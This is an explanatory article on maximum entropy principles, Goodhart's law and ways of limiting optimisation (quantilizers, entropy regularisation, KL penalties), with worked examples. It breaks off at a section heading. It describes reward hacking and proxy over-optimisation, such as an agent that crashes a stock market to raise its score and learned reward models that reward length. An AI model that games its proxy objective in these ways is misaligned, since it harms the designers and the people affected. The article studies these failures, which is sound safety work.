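# Maximum entropy principles and the problem of over-committing to an objective

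## What does it mean to over-commit to an objective?

A maximum entropy principle is a rule for choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the stated constraints. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a way of forming beliefs from limited information. Researchers in machine learning have since used related rules to choose actions, and are interested in them partly because single-minded optimisation can go wrong. A designer may give an agent (any system that selects actions) a score that captures only part of what the designer wants. The agent over-commits to this objective when it pursues the score so hard that it chooses an action that scores extremely well but that the designer would reject.

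The score is the proxy objective, U, and what the designer wants is the true objective, V. Nobody has fully written V down, and the designer may not fully know it. The error cost of an action, c = U − V, is how much the proxy overrates that action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. U and V agree well enough for most trades, but c is enormous for a trade that brings down the market.

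*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the gap between U and V from the gap between the training objective and what the trained system does. Optimizing the proxy U less strongly addresses the first gap, but it doesn't help if the system fails to pursue U.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

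El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn both adages into claims that can be proved or refuted. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy (U = V + c in the notation above), keep only the top fraction α of options as ranked by the measure, and examine how well the measure and the goal still correlate within that group. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation shrinks to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

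Which of these happens depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. Suppose measure and goal correlate at 0.99 over all options and the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation allows selection down to about the top two options in a hundred billion before the correlation becomes unreliable. If extreme discrepancies are much more common, as under a power law, they suggest stopping at the top 14%. At a correlation of 0.9, they suggest stopping at the top 49%, which keeps about half the options. So a high correlation on ordinary options is not enough to determine how hard one may optimise. The independence assumption also matters, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version without it.

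### Why maximising finds the errors

Part of the explanation is statistical. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if a decision-maker takes estimates at face value and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are worth zero and each estimate carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, because picking the highest tends to select an option whose noise was positive. Statisticians are still working on the remedy. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on what the decision-maker is trying to get right.

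The curse can occur without over-commitment. In the three-option case, the decision-maker is disappointed but could not have chosen better. In other cases, correcting the scores changes the choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives an example where true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. An option that scores 10.5 is then almost certainly worth 0.5, while one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2. Naive maximisation picks the first option, while a Bayesian who knows how the noise works picks the second, better one. A Bayesian correction deserves trust only if the prior describes the real errors.

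In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them, which they called "regressional", is the optimizer's curse. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the correlation fails when someone intervenes on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned score that rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high score then produces answers that are longer but not better. In the extremal kind, optimisation moves outside the range of options over which the correlation held. In the adversarial kind, another agent manipulates the proxy. *Embedded Agency* singles out the extremal kind as especially worrying because weak optimisation may show no sign of it. Methods that limit how hard a system optimises address this kind most directly.

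Designers also leave things out of objectives, and these errors need not look like noise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a content-recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, its optimum has about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a true total of about 14.1. As the system optimizes this proxy from a feed with high diversity and well-being, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens whichever pair of attributes the designer chooses.

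An optimiser can keep raising the proxy as long as taking a little from an attribute the proxy omits frees resources for one it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and any level of utility, complete optimisation leaves utility below that level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. (The proof assumes that the feasible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set.) The theorem covers only complete optimisation, so the designer could still benefit from stopping early.

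The misstatement can be small. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can wait at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. The goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy assigns the stepping stone a reward of only M/20, the policy with the highest average proxy reward waits there and never goes on to the goal.

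*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising a proxy reward can help the true objective up to some point and then hurt it, and that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. The early gains are a problem for a designer because they look like evidence that the proxy works.

### Measuring spread and departure

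To hold back by a definite amount, one needs to measure how an agent behaves. A policy, π, is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. A reference distribution, π₀, is a trusted or ordinary way of acting, such as the probabilities with which a human would take each action. The calculations below use two actions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference distribution and 0.5 each under the policy.

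Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

The even policy has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the reference policy has 0.325, and a policy that always takes the same action has zero. These values are in nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

The density ratio π(a)/π₀(a) is how many times more likely an action is under the policy than under the reference. For the rarer action, it is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

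KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under π, of the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/π₀(a)].

The KL divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.368 nats. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one ratio is huge. A policy that raises an action's probability from 0.00001 to 0.01 has a density ratio of 1,000 for that action, but the action adds only 0.069 nats to the divergence.

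If the reference π₀ treats all n actions as equally likely, then KL(π‖π₀) = ln n − H(π), so a policy with higher entropy has a smaller KL divergence from the reference. With any other reference, a policy can have higher entropy and still be further from the reference.

Exponential tilting shifts a reference distribution towards high scores. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/τ), where U is the score and τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A higher temperature means weaker pursuit of the proxy. If the common action scores 0 and the rare one scores 1, the weights at τ = 1 are 0.9 and 0.1 × e = 0.272, and rescaling gives the rare action a probability of 0.232. At τ = 0.5, its probability is 0.451.

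### Four plans

The following example is small enough to work by hand, and it lets one compare the methods on the same numbers.

| Plan | Reference probability π₀ | Proxy score U | True value V | Error cost c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 (the exploit) | 0.001 | 10 | −20 | 30 |

The plans could be strategies for the stock-market agent, with the exploit as the one that causes the crash. The proxy is exactly right about three plans and badly wrong about the fourth. Real proxies are messier, but the example isolates the extremal case.

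An agent that follows the reference scores an average of 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.049 × 3 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.357 on the proxy. Its true average is 1.327, because the exploit contributes −0.02 instead of 0.01. The proxy therefore overstates the average by 0.03, which nobody would notice. Someone who watched the agent make a hundred decisions would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit.

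The maximiser always takes the exploit, which scores 10 on the proxy but has a true score of −20. The reference takes it with probability 0.001, so the maximiser's density ratio on the exploit is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and its KL divergence from the reference is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. The average error also grows by a factor of 1,000, from 0.03 to 30. Without the exploit, the maximiser would have taken plan 3, with a proxy score and a true score of 3, so maximising is harmless when the proxy is right.

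### Doubt about facts, doubt about the goal, and dice

Probabilities enter this subject in different roles, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Uncertainty about facts is uncertainty about what will happen, such as whether the stock-market agent's trade will make money. The agent can handle this by averaging U over the possible outcomes, and the scores in the table may already be such averages.

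An agent can predict every outcome and still be uncertain about the objective. It might foresee the crash in full detail without knowing whether the designer minds. Evidence about the designer might settle that, but more data about markets would not.

Randomness in action is a property of an agent's behaviour, not its beliefs. An agent that is certain about everything can still roll dice to pick a plan, and one that is unsure whether the exploit is worth 10 or −20 can average the two values and then take a single plan with probability 1. Randomness and uncertainty are easy to confuse because the same entropy formula applies to policies and beliefs. The reference in the example has an entropy of 0.751 nats, which measures how varied its choices are, not how uncertain anyone is. Randomness is also different from caution. Choosing among the four plans with equal probability has the highest possible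 entropy, 1.386 nats, but a true average of −3.5.

### Four ways of holding back

Maximum-entropy inference selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy given constraints. It is a rule about what to believe, so using it to decide what to do requires a further argument.

An entropy-regularised policy maximises expected proxy score plus τ times its own entropy. It therefore gives up some score for more varied behaviour, and the temperature τ sets how much score it will give up for each extra unit of entropy.

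A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI introduced in 2015, ranks actions by the proxy and samples from the best fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1% of that distribution's probability mass, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty trains a language model to maximize its score minus τ times its KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is usually the same model before this stage of training.

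Any of these may behave well in a particular test. A guarantee is something stronger, namely a bound on true loss, given a stated assumption about the error. The expected true value of a policy splits into two parts:

E_π[V] = E_π[U] − E_π[c].

The agent can calculate the expected score but not the expected loss from error. A guarantee puts an upper bound on that loss.

No such ceiling exists without an assumption. Suppose a policy, which could be the reference itself, chooses some action with probability p > 0. If that action has an error cost of L/p and all the others have zero, the expected loss is L, which can be arbitrarily large. The assumption might be that c is small on average under the reference, that c belongs to some known set of possible errors, or that extreme values of c are sufficiently rare. In the four-plan example, the average error cost under the reference is at most 0.03,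 so a bound derived from that assumption would hold. The assumption that no plan has an error cost above 5 is false, but a hundred observed decisions would probably not have revealed this.

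## Why choose the probabilities with the highest entropy?

Jaynes wanted a rule for someone who knows a few averages and needs a full set of probabilities. For example, a physicist may know the average energy of the molecules in a gas and nothing about any single molecule. Many distributions fit that average. The usual reason for choosing the one with the highest entropy is that it is "maximally non-committal" about whatever the evidence leaves open (Williamson, 2024, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*).

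That reason needs an argument, because there are many ways to measure how spread out a distribution is, and maximizing different measures gives different distributions.

### The exponential form

Suppose that x ranges over a finite set of possibilities, and that the only known fact is that some quantity f(x) has the average F. The task is to find the probabilities p(x) that have the highest entropy, add up to one and give f the right average. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, set out the standard method, which attaches an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each requirement:

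L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + λ₀[Σ p(x) − 1] + λ[Σ p(x)f(x) − F].

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(x) is zero:

−ln p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + λf(x) = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives an exponential, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes the constant:

p(x) = exp(λf(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λf(x)).

The remaining multiplier, λ, is chosen so that the average of f equals F. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one solution. Each additional known average adds a term to the exponent. If no averages are known, all the probabilities are equal.

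Jaynes used the example of a die that averages 4.5 spots, where a fair die averages 3.5. Here λ is 0.371, so each face is about 1.449 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) lists the probabilities of faces 1 to 6, which round to 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 1.614 nats, compared with 1.792 for a fair die. Many other dice also average 4.5. One that shows only 4s and 5s, equally often, has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the average alone gives no reason to rule out the other four faces.

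### Counting sequences

One defence of the principle is based on counting the orders in which rolls can occur. Five 4s and five 5s average 4.5 and can come in 252 orders. One 1, one 3, two 4s, three 5s and three 6s also average 4.5, but they can come in 50,400 orders. In general, if face k comes up n_k times in N rolls, the number of orders is N!/(n₁!…n₆!). For large N, this grows roughly as exp(NH), where H is the entropy of the frequencies.

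A small difference in entropy therefore means an enormous difference in the number of possible sequences. A die that shows 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often has an entropy of 1.386, only 0.227 below the maximum. Yet over a thousand rolls, more than 10⁹⁰ times as many sequences have the maximum-entropy frequencies as have the frequencies of this die.

Jaynes made this into a concentration theorem. Among all sequences with the required average, the fraction whose frequencies differ from the maximum-entropy probabilities by more than a fixed margin shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a related result about a single roll from the sample. If the rolls are independent and all faces start out equally likely, the probabilities for that roll, given the sample's average, approach the maximum-entropy ones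 as the sample grows. Grünwald extended this to any block of rolls whose share of the sample shrinks to zero.

The weak point is that every sequence gets equal weight. Someone who weights sequences equally already believes that the die is fair and the rolls are independent. They would consider an average of 4.5 over a thousand rolls extremely unlikely, and the theorem describes what the rolls would probably look like if it happened. Most people would instead conclude that the die is loaded. They would then need a view about how dice come to be loaded, which they can't get from counting sequences.

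Jaynes also stipulated that the analysis must include all the constraints actually operating. Grünwald adds a second constraint to the die, that 4 and 5 each have probability one half. The average is still 4.5, but the vast majority of sequences with that average violate the second constraint. So if a hidden mechanism allows only 4s and 5s, anyone who counts sequences using the average alone will be nearly certain of the wrong frequencies.

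### Consistency axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a route that does not involve sequences at all. They listed conditions that any reasonable rule for turning constraints into probabilities ought to meet, and argued that only entropy maximisation meets them. In the version that Ferro and colleagues give, there are five:

- The rule gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the possibilities makes no difference.
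- It makes no difference whether one treats separate groups of possibilities one at a time or all together.
- Independent information about two systems leads to the same result whether one handles the systems separately or jointly.
- Without any information, all possibilities are equally likely.

The dispute is about the condition on two systems. On a weak reading, the joint answer only has to agree with the separate answers about each system. On a strong reading, it must also treat the two systems as statistically independent unless the information links them. Ferro and colleagues point out that Shore and Johnson's proof uses the strong reading. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, had already objected that the uniqueness proofs either contain flaws or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that a wider class of measures,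 the Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, likewise found a one-parameter family of entropies that the axioms allow. A member of the family maximises

(Σ p(x)^r)^(1/(1−r)),

and Shannon's entropy corresponds to the limit as r approaches 1.

Suppose two dice each average 4, and nothing is known about any connection between them. With r = 2, each die has a probability of 0.095 of showing a 1, whether the dice are solved separately or together. But solving them together gives a pair of 1s a probability of 0.004, while independent dice would have 0.095² = 0.009. Maximizing Shannon's entropy always gives the product of the separate probabilities.

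Defenders of Shannon's entropy can argue that the principle should avoid committing to a correlation without evidence. Ferro and colleagues answer that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none, and they recommend other entropies for strongly correlated systems. The axioms therefore single out Shannon's entropy only for people who accept independence as the default, which is a substantive assumption, though one many would accept.

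### A game between a forecaster and Nature

The third defence is about the loss from being wrong, so it is the closest of the three to the problem of a faulty objective. Flemming Topsøe published it in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid generalised it in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004).

A forecaster announces a probability q(x) for each face x of a die. An opponent, called Nature, chooses the die's real probabilities P, which must give an average roll of 4.5. If face x comes up, the forecaster's loss is −ln q(x), called the logarithmic loss. It is small if the forecaster gave that face a high probability and infinite if the forecaster gave it probability zero.

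If the forecaster knew P, the best forecast would be P itself, and the average loss would be the entropy of P. If Nature had to choose first and the forecaster could see its choice, Nature would maximize the average loss by choosing the die with the highest entropy, which is 1.614.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't see P but can still announce the maximum-entropy probabilities. The payment is then 2.912 if a 1 comes up, and it falls by 0.371 with each further spot, down to 1.057 for a 6. Because it falls in equal steps, the average payment depends only on the average number of spots. The constraint fixes that at 4.5, so Nature can't raise the average payment by choosing a different P. For a die that shows only 4s and 5s, the average payment is (1.799 + 1.428)/2 = 1.614, and for one that shows only 3s and 6s, it is (2.170 + 1.057)/2 = 1.614.

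Could another forecast do better? Against the maximum-entropy die P*, any forecast q costs on average

H(P*) + KL(P*‖q),

and the second term is positive unless q equals P*. Every other forecast therefore has a worst case above 1.614. For example, a forecaster who puts 0.4 on each of 4 and 5 and 0.05 on each other face pays only 0.916 if the die shows nothing but 4s and 5s, but pays 2.996 if it shows nothing but 3s and 6s. The maximum-entropy forecast is the minimax choice, the one whose worst case is best. The forecaster was free to announce probabilities with a different average, and Grünwald and Dawid stress that the best forecast satisfies the constraint as a result of the analysis, not because they required it.

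This argument relies on a concern with the worst case instead of an assumption that sequences are equally likely. The drawback is that a forecaster who has good reason to think that most loaded dice are loaded in a particular way can do better on average by using that knowledge. Grünwald and Dawid are neutral about whether anyone should adopt the principle, and they note that minimax methods have problems of their own.

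Grünwald considered a forecaster who predicts a long series of outcomes whose recorded averages must match the constraints. The maximum-entropy forecast has the best worst-case loss per prediction. It also has the best worst-case total loss when one or two averages are constrained, but with three or more, some other forecasts consistently beat it.

### Other losses have other entropies

That argument depends heavily on the payment rule, which suits some problems well. In data compression, for instance, −log q(x) is essentially the length of the code for x, and Topsøe stated his result in those terms. Grünwald and Dawid considered other losses. For a given loss, they define the entropy of P as the smallest average loss that someone who knows P can achieve. Under fairly general conditions, maximising this entropy leads to the choice with the smallest worst-case average loss.

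The same die illustrates how much the answer can change. Under quadratic loss (also called the Brier score), the forecaster pays the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so the corresponding entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)². In a guessing game, the forecaster names one face and loses 1 if it doesn't come up, so the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. These are the highest-entropy dice with an average of 4.5:

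| Loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Quadratic | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Maximizing the rival entropy with r = 2 also gives the quadratic row, so that entropy gives the robust forecast under quadratic loss instead of logarithmic loss. The last row assigns zero probability to a 1 or a 2, so as a forecast under logarithmic loss it would risk an infinite loss. In the guessing game, it describes the die that is hardest to guess.

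In the guessing game, the best action also differs from the highest-entropy distribution. The forecaster can guarantee a 25% success rate by naming 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This works because the probability of naming face x is always at least 0.1x − 0.2, which averages 0.25 on any permitted die. Always naming 6 also succeeds 25% of the time against the die in the table, but never against a die that shows only 4s and 5s, so knowing the highest-entropy distribution is not enough to choose the best action.

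The minimax argument also requires the permitted set to be convex, meaning that it includes all mixtures of its members. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Each possibility has zero entropy, and adopting either as a forecast risks an infinite loss. The robust forecast is 50–50, which is neither of them. If mixtures are also permitted, 50–50 has the highest entropy, so the maximum-entropy and robust forecasts agree. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extends the theorem to density matrices, the quantum counterparts of probability distributions. Its proof requires convex, closed and bounded sets of options for both players, and a loss that is linear in Nature's choice (up to a constant) and convex in the decision-maker's. The proof doesn't depend on the logarithm, so the robustness comes from the structure of the game, and the choice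 of loss determines the corresponding entropy.

### How should one count the possibilities?

An old objection is that the probabilities depend on how one describes the problem. With no constraints, the principle gives each of the four plans in the earlier example a probability of 0.25. If someone lists two variants of plan 1 separately, there are five plans, and the exploit's probability falls to 0.2, although nothing about the exploit has changed.

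The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If all volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, only an eighth do.

The standard repair is to state a starting distribution π₀ explicitly and choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it, among those that satisfy the constraints. Rewriting lengths as volumes then changes both distributions together, and the conclusion stays the same. The solution has the form

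p(x) = π₀(x) exp(λf(x)) / Z,

where Z again rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is exponential tilting, and the original principle is the special case in which π₀ is uniform.

Someone still has to choose π₀. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) proposes deriving it from symmetries. For example, a person who doesn't know which unit a measurement uses should hold the same beliefs after a change of units. This works when the problem has a clear symmetry, but the four plans have none that determines whether plan 1 counts as one plan or two. The repair therefore makes the dependence on description visible without removing it.

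### Does it conflict with Bayesian conditioning?

A Bayesian who expects to receive information should already hold probabilities equal to the average of those they might hold after receiving it. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy violates this requirement.

With no information about a die with three faces, 1, 2 and 3, the principle gives each face a probability of 1/3. If the average turns out to be 2.5, the exponential form gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If it turns out to be 1.5, the same numbers appear in reverse order. Someone who thinks these two averages are equally likely, and no others possible, should therefore give the middle face 0.268 now, because it has that probability in both cases, but the principle gives it 1/3. In general, the middle face's probability once the average is known is 1/(1 + e^λ + e^−λ), which is below 1/3 unless λ is zero,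 and λ is zero only when the average is 2. So the probabilities before and after learning the average are consistent only for someone who is already certain that it will be 2.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, denied that this was an inconsistency. They observed that the initial equal probabilities already imply an average, which is 2 for the three-faced die. A defender can therefore treat a report that the average is 2.5 as replacing the initial assumptions, so that conditioning does not apply. But the principle then provides little guidance on how to learn, and one needs another way to tell whether new information replaces the old or adds to it.

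*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) reconciles the two methods in a different way. It treats the whole distribution as unknown, like the mix of balls in an urn nobody has looked inside, and gives distributions with higher entropy a higher prior probability. Maximum entropy then becomes a special case of Bayesian inference. This restores consistency, but the preference for entropy is now an assumption in the prior, and a Bayesian with a different prior need not share it.

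In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld examined how far maximum entropy agrees with Bayesian conditioning. If both methods start from equal probabilities, they give the same result when the constraint is only that an event has occurred. For Jaynes's die, however, he showed that no Bayesian model that ignores the order of the rolls reproduces the maximum-entropy predictions. Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that the conflict also arises with their generalised entropies.

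### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen posed the best-known puzzle in 1981, using a character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is a soldier lost in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each territory is split equally into a headquarters area and a second area, so she gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. She then hears by radio that, if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is 3/4.

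Among the distributions that fit the message, the one closest to Judy's original in KL divergence raises the probability of Blue territory to 0.533, even though the message seems to carry no information about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. Red becomes less likely because the message requires a change in the distribution within Red, which adds to the divergence, and none within Blue. Any other probability in the message except 1/2 would also have raised the probability of Blue. Judy could therefore predict before she switched on the radio that her probability for Blue would probably rise and could not fall, which is the same fault that Friedman and Shimony found.

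Defenders can point to the extreme case where the message puts the probability at 1, which rules out Red's second area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally likely quarters, two of them Blue, so Blue's probability rises to 2/3. The answer for 3/4 lies between 1/2 and 2/3, as one might expect. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* also defends the result and argues that opponents misapply assumptions about independence. In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020), Anubav Vasudevan suggests that Judy charitably assumes her informant's message leaves out nothing relevant. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the informant decided what to report, which the constraint doesn't specify.

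### When the average comes from a sample

In the die puzzle so far, 4.5 has been the true expected value of a roll. In practice, people usually know only the average of some rolls, and treating that average as the expected value can be badly wrong when there are few rolls. After a single roll of 6, for example, the sample average is 6, and the only distribution with that expected value gives every other face zero probability.

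This is less absurd for large samples, but the concentration theorem does not justify applying the average to future rolls. The theorem covers only the rolls that produced the average. If all sequences are equally likely, the rolls are independent, so the next roll has a 1/6 chance of being a 6 whatever the earlier average was. Using the average to predict future rolls requires assuming that it is evidence about the die, which is not part of the theorem.

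In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), Uffink rejects Jaynes's argument for equating sample averages with expected values and examines several alternatives. He finds that the choice between them is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning. This matters when applying the method to a learned objective, because the data would usually be sample averages.

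### From beliefs to actions

The case for the principle is strongest when someone knows the constraints, has a good reason for the starting distribution and faces logarithmic loss. Even then, as Jaynes presented it, the principle supplies only the prior probabilities in a decision problem, and the loss function is a separate input. In the forecasting game, Nature chooses only a die, so the game doesn't settle how an agent should act when the reward itself is in doubt.

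In the example of the four plans, suppose the agent treats the proxy score of 10 as the known average of the exploit's true value. The highest-entropy distribution with that average may be very spread out, but its average is still 10, so an agent that maximises expected value will take the exploit. Now suppose the agent knows only that the exploit is worth either 10 or −20. The principle gives each value a probability of one half, for an average of −5, and the same agent takes plan 3 every time. The agent maximises entropy and then expected value in both cases, and it avoids the exploit in the second only because it was given a different constraint.

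## Does uncertainty about the objective justify choosing at random?

Uncertainty about the objective doesn't give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to choose at random. Justifying random choice takes a further premise, such as that the agent faces an opponent, that thinking takes effort, or that the agent lacks memory.

### Why expected utility favours a single action

Suppose the agent gives probability pᵢ to objective Uᵢ. The expected value of a policy is

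Σᵢ pᵢ Σₐ π(a)Uᵢ(a) = Σₐ π(a)Ū(a), where Ū(a) = Σᵢ pᵢUᵢ(a).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers Ū(a), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So the action with the highest Ū does at least as well as any lottery over actions. A lottery ties with it only if every action it might select also has the highest Ū. Greater uncertainty about the objective changes Ū, but the policy's value is still linear in π.

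In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) sets out this Bayesian argument and asks which of its premises could fail. The argument assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to the objectives and that the objectives share a common scale, since doubling every score under one objective can change which action has the highest average. It also assumes that an action's value doesn't depend on whether the agent chose it deliberately or by lot.

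### What a coin flip protects

Suppose two objectives, A and B, are equally likely to be the right one.

| Option | Score under A | Score under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| y | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between x and y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option z has the best average and the best worst case, so a Bayesian and a minimax agent both choose it. If z instead scores −1 under both objectives, the minimax agent flips the coin, because the flip's worst average is 0, compared with −1 for z and −10 for x or y. The Bayesian is indifferent between x, y and the flip, but would strictly prefer x if A were slightly more likely than B.

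The zeros in the coin's row are averages. If A is right, the agent takes x and scores 10 half the time, and takes y and scores −10 the other half. Overall, the designer gets −10 half the time, as often as if the agent always took x. z is the only option that rules out −10.

Tossing a coin helps only if the opponent must choose the objective before it lands. An opponent who chooses after seeing the result can impose −10 every time, so the minimax choice is then z, whose worst case is −1.

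The economist Howard Raiffa proposed the same hedge, choosing at random, in 1961 for bets with unknown odds. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) tested how people respond to it. Subjects could bet on white, which won with a known probability of 49%, or on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that held green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Some could also let a coin choose between green and yellow, which wins 50% of the time whatever the urn contains. With no further explanation, 26% took the coin and 37% bet on white. Among people who watched a video explaining the 50% figure, 67% took the coin. Only 41% took it among those who watched a different video, which explained that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed.

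Both videos were accurate, because they describe the same gamble before and after the toss. An agent that dislikes unknown odds may want to toss again when it sees the result, so the hedge works only if the agent commits to accepting that result. *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, a 2025 model of choice under unknown odds, even describes decision-makers who gain nothing from randomising beforehand.

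The case for choosing at random is much stronger when there is a real opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who learns your policy before moving will beat any predictable one. As Icard notes, the opponent's move then depends on your choice of policy, so the linearity argument no longer applies. But a faulty proxy usually involves no opponent. A designer may still plan for the worst as a precaution, and whether randomising is justified then depends on which errors the imagined opponent may choose. Entropy-regularised policies and quantilizers are each minimax for particular sets of errors.

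### Noisy utilities and the softmax rule

Economists often model choices as the result of maximising a score plus noise. Let the noisy score of action a be U(a) + τg, where each action has its own independent g from a Gumbel distribution (one of the extreme-value distributions), for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write w(a) for exp(U(a)/τ) and W for the sum of these weights. The noisy score of a then falls below t with probability exp(−w(a)e^(−t/τ)). To find how often a wins, multiply the density of its score at t by the probability that every other score is lower, and integrate over t:

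P(a wins) = ∫ (w(a)/τ) e^(−t/τ) exp(−We^(−t/τ)) dt = w(a)/W.

The softmax rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(U(a)/τ). It is also the entropy-regularised policy at temperature τ. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, credit the economist Daniel McFadden with showing that extreme-value noise can produce this rule.

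The rule's meaning depends on what the noise g represents. If g stands for tastes that the agent knows and an observer does not, the agent is maximising, and its choices look random only to the observer. If g is the agent's own error in reading the scores, softmax describes its mistakes, and the agent would do better by making fewer. If the true objective is U plus g, and the agent can't see g, the best choice is the action with the highest U, because the noise has the same mean for every action. None of these readings gives a reason to add randomness on purpose.

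Critics of softmax also object to its independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Softmax gives two equally good options a probability of 1/2 each. If an exact copy of the first is added, all three get 1/3, so the first option and its copy together get 2/3. The probabilities depend on how the options are counted, which is also an old problem in assigning probabilities to possibilities.

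### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson suggested that someone who is still learning could draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then do whatever would be best if it were true. Applied to objectives, this method, called Thompson sampling, chooses x when it draws A and y when it draws B. It never chooses z, even when z scores 4 under both, because z is not the best option under either. For a single decision, Thompson sampling therefore scores 0 on average, while choosing z would score 4.

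If the agent instead chooses repeatedly and sees the true score after each choice, trying x or y once reveals which objective is right, and every later choice earns 10. Over two rounds this averages 10 in total, while taking z twice earns 8. This gain comes from information, so always starting with x would do just as well as choosing between x and y at random. More generally, Icard argues that a Bayesian who can work through all the possible sequences has a best plan for exploring that never requires randomizing. Thompson sampling, which does randomize, is attractive because it is much easier to carry out.

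Exploration also requires feedback about V, because an agent that observes only the proxy learns nothing about V, however often it tries. And if a trial means crashing the market, the agent causes harm by running it.

### A cost of thinking

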